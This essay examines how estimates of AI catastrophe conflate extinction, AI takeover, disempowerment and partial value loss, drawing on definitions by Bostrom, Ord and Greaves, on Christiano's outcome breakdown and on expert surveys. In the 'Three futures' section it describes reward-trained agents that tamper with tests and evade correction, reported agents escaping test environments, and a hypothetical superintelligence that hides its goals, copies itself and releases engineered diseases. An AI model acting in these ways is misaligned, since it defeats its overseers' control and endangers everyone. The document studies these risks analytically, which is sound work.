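# Extinction, AI takeover and partial loss of value as separate outcomes in AI risk estimates

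## The outcomes that "AI doom" can mean

p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to bring about a catastrophe. AI researchers had traded such numbers among themselves for years before most people heard of them. Then, in September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". By the count in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, his post drew over 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him in public: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger's own figure was above 10% within the next decade.

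Hubinger meant the death of every human being. Others who spoke up that week meant something different or broader. Samuel Marks, who also does safety research at Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in a post that Revkin (2026) reprinted in *Are We Cooked?*. Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit on 9 September, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He later adds that if people permanently lose control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, "then most people could die", which is still short of everyone. Chivers (2026) introduced the news with Christiano's words about control under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, so anyone skimming would have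 taken the two for the same warning.

Writers who define the term also disagree. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) strictly as the probability that AI causes human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, asks what doom is and answers with persistent botnets and the effects of AI products on ordinary people, both far short of extinction. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, published in October, doom is "gradual disempowerment", a slow handover in which people matter less and less to how the world runs. On the forums where the term developed, some people use it for a universe full of AIs whose existence has no moral worth, whatever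 happens to biological humans.

The dates also differed. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces Coxon's post, which referred to the end of the decade, next to Hubinger's, which gave a ten-year period. Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later presented the figure as the chance of destruction by 2030.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) recommends tying a forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. He borrows this approach from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years checking experts' predictions. Harford concedes that waiting is not much use when the predicted event is everyone's death. The forecast still needs an objective measure, though, and p(doom) doesn't have one. Harford also describes a newer project of Tetlock's in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI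 disasters of various sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Those events are clear enough to check, but a count of deaths would miss a world in which AIs rule and nobody dies.

In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026), who builds computer models of social and economic systems, singles out Marks's parenthetical. He finds it grimly funny and asks which outcomes count as *similarly* bad. The question is fair, and a good deal of the disagreement about AI risk is unstated disagreement over the answer.

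### Three futures

The three cases below are invented. The first two start with misalignment, which means that an AI pursues goals different from the ones its makers intended.

As Christiano described it, companies train their AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever earned the most reward. Developers do not write the agent's goals by hand, so it can end up with a goal that was only correlated with reward. Suppose a coding agent earns reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. Its makers wanted working programs, but the agent may have learned to aim at passing the tests, which it could also do by tampering with them. Such an agent also has a reason to gather resources and to get around the people who would correct it. Some of this has already happened. In a post that appears in Revkin, Marks mentions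 agents from several developers that hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to.

Now suppose a company builds a superintelligence with goals that are wrong in this way. The AI hides this, copies itself onto computers that its makers do not control, and releases several engineered diseases at once. Within a year no humans remain. The factories and power stations keep running because machines operate them. Over time, the AIs take apart the nearby planets for material and spread to other stars. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. What the AIs would then do with the universe, and whether any of it would have value, are separate questions.

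In another future the AIs also win, but they have some slight regard for humans, or lose little by leaving them alone. People keep the Earth. They have excellent medicine and plenty of everything, and may well live longer and more pleasantly than anyone does today. They still hold elections, but only on subjects the AIs do not care about. Neither they nor their descendants can ever take back the armies or the power grid, and the AIs use everything beyond the Earth for their own purposes. This outcome is disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their collective future. It could come about through a sudden seizure of power or through the slow handover that CBS News reported on. It could also be far less comfortable. Benthall heard Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, tell the BBC that anyone curious about life below the top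 intelligence should "go ask a chicken".

The last outcome, partial value loss, can happen even if AIs never rebel. Suppose AIs do what people tell them, and disease and poverty end. A handful of governments then agree on a charter that divides up space and forbids later generations to amend it, but the charter gets something important wrong. It might leave most of the reachable galaxies idle forever, or class conscious digital minds as property. The people living under it might reasonably look back on the signing as the start of a golden age, but they would permanently have only a small fraction of what they could have had. The charter is an example of lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time.

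Nobody in the September argument seems to have had that last future in mind. Probabilities of extinction or AI takeover don't include it. It may count as an "existential catastrophe", the broader term that many researchers prefer, depending on how much of the possible value must be lost to qualify.

### Do humans survive, and whose values govern?

These futures differ on two questions: whether humans survive, and whose values determine how all the matter and energy within reach is used in the long run. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to both, which is why headline writers conflate "extinction" and "takeover". Two more cases, added at the bottom of the table, show that any combination of answers is possible.

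| Future | Do humans survive? | Whose values govern? | Human extinction? | AI takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs kill everyone and settle space | No | The AIs' | Yes | Yes |
| AIs rule, humans live comfortably on Earth | Yes | The AIs' | No | Yes |
| Humans stay in charge and settle for less | Yes | Some humans' | No | No |
| People use AI to build a virus that kills everyone, and the machines run down | No | Nobody's | Yes | No |
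| Humans die out, and successors carry on what humans cared about | No | Humans' | Yes | No |

The virus case comes from a worry that Benthall examined, that AI will make such a virus easy to design. In this case someone uses the AI as a tool, and the AI never holds power. Once the last computer fails, Earth has no intelligent life and no successors to it. This is empty extinction, which is very different from an outcome in which AIs fill the galaxy, although every human is dead in both. The successors in the bottom row might be AIs that share human values, or descendants so altered that nobody would call them human. Some people would not much mind such an outcome and others would mind it a great deal, even if they agreed on the facts.

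In the row for humans who settle for less, humans survive and human values govern, but most of the possible value is still lost. The two questions are therefore not enough to judge an outcome. It also matters which humans' values govern, and whether those people thought hard before fixing them in place.

Because one event can be both an extinction and a takeover, the probabilities do not simply add. Take somebody (the numbers are made up) who thinks that an AI takeover has a 20% chance of happening, that a takeover would kill everyone half the time, and that there is another 1% chance of AI-assisted extinction with no takeover. The chance of extinction is then

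0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.11, or 11%.

The chance of at least one of the two outcomes is 11% + 20% − 10% = 21%, since the 10% chance that a takeover kills everyone is included in both figures. This person could truthfully report a p(doom) of 11%, 20% or 21%, depending on which outcomes they count as doom. Adding the first two figures would wrongly give 31%.

The result of that sum depends heavily on the "half the time" figure, which people disagree about. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, does not expect machines to try to take over any time soon. But he also complained that even someone who granted that machines would have the motive and superintelligence would still have to explain how these lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". This second objection is to the step from takeover to extinction, so it does not change the chance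 of a takeover.

Christiano's later remarks referred to several different outcomes. On 10 November he told an audience in Toronto that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident", as Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. This claim is about individual deaths and could be true without extinction. In the same lecture he gave one combined figure for the chance that within a year a listener would be dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage, which Wilkins (2026) quoted in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. Less than a week later, on a podcast, he gave a figure about half that size for an AI takeover in the next year. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, correctly names the outcome as takeover. The two figures are consistent because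 the first covers more outcomes, including some in which the AIs do a lot of damage but lose.

### What there is to lose

How bad each outcome is depends partly on how much of the cosmic endowment humanity loses. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It includes billions of galaxies, but it is limited because the universe is expanding and the most distant galaxies recede too fast for anything sent from here to reach them, even at the speed of light. If humans live comfortably on Earth under AI rule, they lose all of the endowment except one planet. A person can therefore be fairly hopeful about human survival and still think it very likely that humanity will lose nearly everything it might have had.

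Whether a loss like that matters is a moral question, and a few standard positions recur. Totalism is the view that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, whoever has it. To a totalist, eleven billion good lives are better than ten billion equally good ones, whether or not the lives are human and wherever they are. So the future in which AIs kill everyone might be close to worthless if the AIs feel nothing, or enormously valuable if they are happy and very numerous. The killing still counts, but it is small compared with the total well-being at stake. A totalist would judge the future in which humans settle for less to be terrible, however content its inhabitants are.

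The cosmopolitan view is that beings unlike humans, and their lives and projects, can matter for their own sake. Totalists are usually cosmopolitans, but a cosmopolitan need not be a totalist. Cosmopolitans may care about knowledge, beauty or friendship as well as well-being, and may refuse to add these up into a single total. They also don't have to value every nonhuman being, and might well find nothing to value in an AI that turned galaxies into paperclips.

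On person-affecting views, by contrast, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people who exist or will exist anyway. Killing eight billion people is then about as bad as an outcome can be. But the later people who now will never be born are not victims, because they never exist to be harmed. Nor is it bad if galaxies stay empty. Person-affecting views belong to a broader family of human-centred views, which give special weight to people now alive, to humanity's survival or to human self-government. Someone who prizes self-government will think that humans under AI rule have lost something serious, even if they are all comfortable and happy.

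People in this debate mostly use expected value to weigh uncertain outcomes. They multiply how good or bad each outcome is by its probability and add up the results. For example, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers supposed that mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%. With more than eight billion people alive, that would save over eight million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8 billion). Gowers used "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI, though the term is normally short for "existential risk", which is broader.

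That sum counts only the people alive now. In describing what such a catastrophe would put at risk, Benthall counted all the human life that would otherwise continue until the sun burns out. As a rough illustration, suppose ten billion people are alive at any one time, each lives a hundred years, and this continues for a billion years. That makes 10^17 lives, and 0.1% of them is a hundred trillion, which is more than ten million times the earlier figure at the same probability.

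Neither sum includes a loss if AIs rule but leave humans comfortable on Earth, because nobody dies and new generations are still born. A totalist who also counts the value of what happens in other galaxies may find the same future disastrous or splendid, depending on what the AIs do there.

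## How existential catastrophe, takeover and extinction are defined

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the idea of existential risk, defined it to cover more than extinction. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is that outcome. He sorted these catastrophes into four classes, using "posthumanity" to mean, roughly, a civilisation whose members have abilities far beyond those of present humans.

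- Bangs: Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose.
- Crunches: human life goes on in some form, but humankind can never develop into posthumanity.
- Shrieks: posthumanity arrives, but only as "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable".
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then changes, slowly and irreversibly, until the things people value have vanished or survive only to a "minuscule degree".

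In one of Bostrom's bangs, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. In one of his shrieks, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and pursues its faulty goals. An AI takeover that spares humans would be a shriek if the AI's goals realise only a sliver of what was possible and desirable. Some futures in which no AI takes over would also be shrieks, such as one where a small group controls the first superintelligence and runs the world by the group's own peculiar values.

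### Whose extinction, and whose potential

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, changed both the wording and the classes. An existential risk now threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its chances of developing in desirable ways. The four new classes depend on technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly have. Human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity, and permanent stagnation means that it survives but never reaches it. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". A flaw is dismal if it allows only a small part of the value that was otherwise possible, and irremediable if nobody can feasibly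 correct it afterwards. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later events permanently destroy them.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species. He saw no reason to think that biological species determines what is worth valuing. If AIs killed every human being and went on to build an advanced civilisation across the galaxy, most people would call that human extinction. But if the AIs count as intelligent life, humanity in Bostrom's sense would have survived and matured, and the outcome would be at worst a flawed realisation. One of his own examples fits this reading: machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence, so there is arguably nobody to enjoy the wealth they produce.

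A takeover that spares humans is also judged by how much of the possible value can still be achieved. Whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe in the 2013 sense therefore depends mostly on what the AIs do with everything else, and barely on whether a few billion people survive on Earth. Bostrom acknowledged that extinction and stagnation can be identified by description alone, while flawed realisation and ruination require a value judgement, so two people could agree on every fact about a takeover and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

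Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of rival definitions, treats this as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's definition, since Ord also uses "humanity" as shorthand for a wider group. Ord groups the catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation continues in a terrible form "with little or no value". A takeover that spares humans easily fits the dystopia class if the survivors are miserable. If they are comfortable, Ord's definition may still apply because nearly everything beyond the Earth is closed to them, but "dystopia" describes their lives poorly.

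### Potential and expected value

"Potential" is hard to define exactly. Greaves considers defining it as the value of the best future that remains possible, but hardly anything could destroy potential in that sense. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible, so no potential has been lost, even though such a regime is just the kind of disaster that the term "existential catastrophe" is meant to cover.

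*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) had already described the same problem with a similar regime. If the regime's arrival counts as an existential catastrophe and people later escape, the loss was not permanent. If it does not count, the term excludes something people should try to prevent for the same reasons as an existential catastrophe. The paper therefore proposes defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys "a large fraction" of expected value. On this definition, the regime's arrival is a catastrophe even if there is a way out, and escape is the opposite, an "existential eucatastrophe". A takeover that spares humans also counts if it destroys a large enough fraction of expected value, even if people keep a small chance of regaining control.

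Greaves turns the idea into an inequality. In slightly simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X]).

V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is the "large fraction". E[V] is the expected value of the future, and E[V | C] is the expected value given that an event C happens. If extinction is worth 0, C has to reduce the expected value by more than a fraction α to count as an existential catastrophe.

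Because the loss is measured against what people expected, the same takeover can be a catastrophe for an optimist but not for a pessimist. Suppose a future under AI rule is worth 0.1, a future without it is worth 0.5, extinction is worth 0, and the threshold α is 50%. An optimist who gives takeover a 10% chance starts with an expected value of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46. A takeover cuts that to 0.1, a loss of 78%. A pessimist who gives takeover an 80% chance starts with 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, so the loss is 44%, which is below the threshold. Greaves notes that, in general, an outcome that was nearly certain beforehand may not count as a catastrophe. This makes it hard to compare different people's probabilities of existential catastrophe, because a takeover may not meet the definition for the people who most expect it.

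The inequality above also counts some discoveries as existential catastrophes. Greaves imagines that AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else keeps hoping to overthrow it. When the truth comes out, the expected value of the future collapses, so the discovery itself qualifies. To avoid this, she leans towards a causal version of the calculation, which philosophers call counterfactual imaging and which counts only what an event would bring about. Learning of the lock-in does not cause it, so the catastrophe happened when the dictators took power. Likewise, if nobody noticed an AI takeover at the time, the catastrophe would be the takeover rather than its later discovery.

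### How much has to be lost

Neither "drastic" nor "a large fraction" has a numerical definition. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Some people reserve the term for losses of more than 99.999%, because they think a future with 1% of the possible value could still be unbelievably good.

These thresholds are very far apart. Suppose that about four billion galaxies are within reach and that value is proportional to the number people use well. A civilisation that uses one billion of them well has lost 75% of the value, which is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 90%. A civilisation that uses 40 million well has lost 99%, which meets both thresholds. If the threshold is 99.999%, the outcome is an existential catastrophe only if the civilisation uses fewer than 40,000 galaxies well.

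The assumption that value is proportional to resources is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks value levels off after the first few thousand galaxies would say that a civilisation with 40 million has lost almost nothing. A probability of existential catastrophe is therefore hard to interpret unless the person giving it also says how much loss counts as existential and how they think value grows with resources.

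### Low p(doom), high existential risk

In *Levels of Doom* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, sorts futures into extinction, disempowerment and eutopia without using percentages of value. By "eutopia" he means a future in which biological humans get the resources and freedom to become transhuman beings if they wish, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". A future would not meet this standard if AIs let a few people grow more powerful but only in ornamental roles, or if AIs left people to die of old age against their will. Some other writers use "eutopia" for a future that achieves a set share of the possible value.

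Disempowerment falls between the other two outcomes. Nesov observes that some people take it to mean extinction, while others take it to mean a good life, since many people already feel powerless and are all right. As a result, someone can rebut the claim that AI will kill everybody without weakening the case for disempowerment. Nesov thinks many of the arguments that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist, makes for extinction would still hold as arguments for disempowerment if the AIs cared about humans just enough to preserve them.

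In 2025, Nesov also argued that a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90–98% probability of existential catastrophe. The difference consists of futures in which humans survive, perhaps quite well, but keep only something like the Solar System while AIs take the other galaxies. A listener who hears only "20%" will assume that things will probably turn out fine. When Ben Mann of Anthropic put his "x-risk" at 0–10% in an interview, Nesov thought this would be an unusual claim if Mann meant the term in Bostrom's sense.

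The arithmetic is sound, but the high figure also assumes that the AIs will make poor use of the other galaxies. Nesov regards the Solar System case as solidly within Bostrom's definition. It belongs there only on that assumption, because AIs built on Earth may well count as Earth-originating intelligent life. Someone who expects the AIs to use those galaxies well can accept all of Nesov's forecasts about who ends up with what and still think an existential catastrophe unlikely.

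Other people object to the word "existential" itself. They argue that a war is existential for a country when the country might cease to exist, not when the war merely threatens its future growth. By the same reasoning, an existential risk should be a risk to human existence, and it is misleading to apply the term to missing out on galaxies that humans have never settled. Common usage seems to support them. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, a 2015 essay from a technology think tank, found that writers more often meant human extinction than what Bostrom meant. *Democratising Risk* makes the related complaint that abstract and ambiguous definitions mask moral assumptions, and it recommends studying extinction separately from its ethics.

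Specialists still use the wider meaning. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, gives Bostrom's definition and treats existential risk as related to extinction risk but distinct from it. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word, but keeps it for continuity. The objectors are probably right about how newspaper readers will understand it. But we already have the word "extinction", and if "existential catastrophe" meant the same thing, Bostrom's broader class would need a new name. Cotton-Barratt and Ord sensibly advise saying "extinction risk" whenever that term will do.

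### Control, resources and standing

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws on philosophical work about power to distinguish three meanings of "disempowerment". Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a good life, for instance because AIs have taken the resources they need for food and shelter. Domination means that AIs hold illegitimate power over people, even if they never use it. Power over others is not always domination. A basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their good.

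Domination, disenfranchisement and incapacitation don't always occur together. If humans live comfortably on an Earth that AIs could seize at any moment, they are dominated and disenfranchised, but they can still build good lives. AIs could also incapacitate people by stripping the planet for materials, without ever giving anyone an order.

Bales distinguishes domination, which always has a victim, from the power to get things done, which AIs could gain without humans losing power. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, becomes rich and more capable, and the patients benefit too. Bales thinks severe disempowerment mostly depends on some AIs having very broad goals that stretch far into the future and always call for more resources. An AI that wants only to give good advice on a share trade within the next minute has little use for control of civilisation. For AIs to rule people directly,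 they must also be strong enough to control humans but weak enough to benefit from human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Bales considers the case for such strong assumptions speculative.

He also uses "takeover" narrowly, for AIs that actively seize power. In this sense, humanity could be disempowered without a takeover, for example if the world grew too complex for people to steer or if a small group used AI to rule everyone else. In a broader sense, an AI takeover is any outcome in which AIs that do not share or serve human values hold effectively all power, whether they seized it or people gradually handed it over. The broader sense suits questions about who governs the long-term future, since how AIs gained power matters less there than whether they hold it.

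Even the complete disempowerment of humanity is not by definition an existential catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lays out a well-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which one premise is that power-seeking AIs will fully disempower humanity and another is that this will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that a critic could accept the first premise and reject the second, for example because humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous. His own objection is to an earlier step, because he doubts that AIs will seek power on that scale.

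### Four hard cases

Suppose that humans keep the Solar System and AIs take the rest. The AIs might do this out of slight concern for humans or, as Bales suggests, because humans have weapons that make their territory too hard to conquer. Humans are not extinct, but they are disenfranchised because they have lost their say in most of what civilisation does. Some would deny that people with their own flourishing civilisation are disempowered, and Bales leaves this somewhat open because he thinks the right word depends partly on how bad the situation is. The AIs' reason for restraint also matters, because humans who can defend themselves are in a stronger position than humans who depend on the AIs' goodwill, even if they have the same territory.

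Suppose that humans survive only as uploads, which are minds copied from brains into computers. A successful upload, as Bostrom describes it, keeps the original person's memories, values and consciousness. *Homo sapiens* would still be extinct as a biological species. Greaves thinks that the best extinction-based definition of existential catastrophe concerns "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", and by that standard there has been no extinction if the uploads are conscious. If they are not, and nothing else sentient and intelligent remains, the extinction is complete, even if the uploads still talk like the people they were copied from. If AIs controlled the computers and could pause or delete any upload at will, they would dominate the uploads almost completely, however pleasant the uploads' lives were.

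Even without a takeover, people might alter their own bodies and minds until none of their descendants is recognisably human. Bostrom holds that this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, and that permanently preventing all such change might itself be an existential catastrophe. But he also warns that people can choose badly. If a reliable genie offered humanity any future it asked for, people might ask for one that looked best at the time but was dismally flawed. Bales adds that AIs could exercise power by shaping what people believe and want. If they had done so before the change, it would be hard to say that humans had chosen it.

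In the last case, AIs replace humans and then do something that people today would admire, such as filling the galaxies with happy and curious beings. This is human extinction in the plain sense. Greaves holds that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be an existential catastrophe if the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Even AIs that feel nothing might be acceptable replacements if they created large numbers of other beings whose lives went well. Whether this case is also an AI takeover depends on how much the AIs' values overlap with human ones. They probably overlap a good deal, since people today would admire what the AIs do.

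Humans might have died out because they chose to have fewer children over many generations, or because AIs killed eight billion people in a week. On a totalist reading of the expected-value definition, this difference hardly matters. Someone who thinks the killing is what makes the outcome a catastrophe needs a different definition.

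## What published risk estimates measure

In 2023, Christiano quoted a few probabilities on a podcast and saw people misread them, so he wrote out a separate guess for each outcome he had in mind. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces these guesses with two diagrams of how they relate. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

- AI takeover: 22%. AIs that humans build account for 15 points, and still smarter AIs that those AIs go on to build account for the other 7.
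- Most humans dead within ten years of powerful AI: 20%. Takeover accounts for 11 points, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, account for 9.
- The future irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI: 46%. This is the 22 points for takeover, plus the 9 for mass death without a takeover, plus 15 for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

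Paul Christiano's estimates include several figures that could each be called "the risk from AI": 11% that a takeover kills most people, 20% that most people die, 22% that AIs take over, and 46% that humanity ruins its future in one way or another. They also imply a 31% chance of a takeover, mass death or both (22% for a takeover plus 9% for mass death without one). The highest figure is about four times the lowest, even though all five reflect the same views.

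None of these is a probability of human extinction. Christiano wrote "most humans", and explained in the discussion under his post that he meant more than half. His chance that nobody survives those ten years could be anything up to 20%. By his figures of 11% and 22%, at least half of all takeovers would kill most people. The share could be higher because the 11% covers only deaths in the first ten years.

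The 26-point difference between the 46% and 20% estimates is the probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future but most people are still alive ten years later. A forecast that counted only deaths would leave out more than half of the risk he estimated.

Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% another. They are also three years old. In November 2026 he put the chance of an AI takeover within the next year at about 10%. That one-year risk is nearly half of his old 22% estimate, so he has probably become more pessimistic, but the new figure doesn't show what he now thinks about mass death or other kinds of permanent damage.

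### Lists of p(doom)

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) mentions a survey's "extinction risk" and then lists individual estimates, from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Christiano is listed at 46%, his figure for the broadest outcome. The paper includes a warning that people define doom differently, but the list doesn't show which definition each person used.

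The same list has 20% for Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio as giving a 20% probability "that it turns out catastrophic", and Amodei as giving his range for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither description requires extinction or a takeover. A nuclear war that AI helped to start, and from which civilisation recovered after a century, would arguably fit both.

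Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is on the list at 10%. On the podcast *Doom Debates* he gave more specific estimates of about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050, so extinction made up at least three quarters of his total. Mass death made up at most 43% of Christiano's total (20 out of 46). Christiano's total is nearly four times Buterin's, but the two may not have been far apart on extinction.

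### Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

The figure people most often attribute to AI researchers comes from a survey in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted.

All participants estimated how good or bad the long-run impact would be if machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant also received one of three more direct questions. In the basic version, participants estimated how likely future AI advances were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version replaced "future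 AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third kept the basic wording and added "within the next 100 years".

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

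The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls the 14.4% in the table "extinction risk", although the question was not only about extinction.

Two respondents could both answer 5% even if one is sure that AIs that took control would kill everybody and the other is sure that they would keep people alive and comfortable. It is unclear whether theட second outcome counts, because people would have permanently lost control, but a respondent might think that pleasant lives make the loss less than "severe", or at least not similar to extinction. The wording also doesn't settle whether permanent rule by a few humans would disempower "the human species". The question doesn't cover what the AIs would do with the rest of the universe.

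The answers appear inconsistent. Extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, yet the group asked the narrower question gave the higher median. A future as bad as extinction should also count as "extremely bad", but the mean for extremely bad outcomes was only 9%. Perhaps some researchers don't think severe disempowerment is extremely bad, or perhaps dividing 100% among five outcomes lowered their numbers. Because the medians were close, Grace and colleagues suggested that extinction and disempowerment account for most of the "extremely bad" answers, but the means are so far apart that I would not rely on that suggestion.

 

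The 5% median for extinction or disempowerment is an upper limit on the median for extinction alone, because each researcher's probability of extinction can't exceed their answer for the two outcomes combined. The median for extinction alone could be 4% or 0.1%.

Respondents to a smaller survey from February 2026 interpreted such a question in different ways. Before a summit on existential risk, 59 attendees who work on the subject professionally estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The median was 25%. In the comments, one attendee put extinction below 10% and disempowerment much higher, adding that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count it as disempowerment if humanity's considered preferences still shaped the future, even with no humans around. A third wondered how much control most people have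 over their lives now.

The 2023 results are still the standard ones. AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent results in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that those from a 2024 round "should be out soon". In January 2026, the blog of AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, still listed only a reanalysis of the 2023 data and a guide to the method.

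Other researchers have since put nearly the same question to different respondents, and the answers clearly depend a great deal on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event before it began. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had changed the wording slightly. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers 241 AI models. The researchers asked each model to name the most likely cause, such as loss of control, but not to split its figure between extinction and disempowerment. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three quarters of the forecasters gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance, while only 38% of the AI authors had given them 10% or more.

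### Counting deaths

Forecasting tournaments need questions that somebody could one day settle, so their organisers tend to ask how many people will die. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

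Rose Hadshar explains in a write-up of the AI results that a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 humans remained. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%. For all causes together, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives superforecasters' estimates as 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, and experts' estimates as 20% and 6%.

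These definitions are much clearer than "disempowerment", but an AI takeover that kills no one counts under neither of them. Some of the reasons for the low extinction figures also don't apply to takeover. Hadshar reports that some participants doubted AIs would bother to kill the millions of people who live in very remote places. The participants may be right, but those people and their descendants might still live under AI rule permanently.

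Hadshar compares the superforecasters' 0.38% with Ord's estimate of 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, and notes that Ord's definition is broader. Some of the 26-fold gap must come from the additional outcomes and twenty additional years that Ord's estimate covers, rather than from disagreement about the risk, though nobody can tell how much.

The way organisers ask for a probability can affect the answer even more than the definition does. When the institute surveyed members of the public, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question format. The estimates were far lower when people first saw example odds for unlikely events. Grace and colleagues cite this result as a warning about their own numbers. Experts are probably less suggestible, but the finding is a good reason not to make much of the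 difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.2%.

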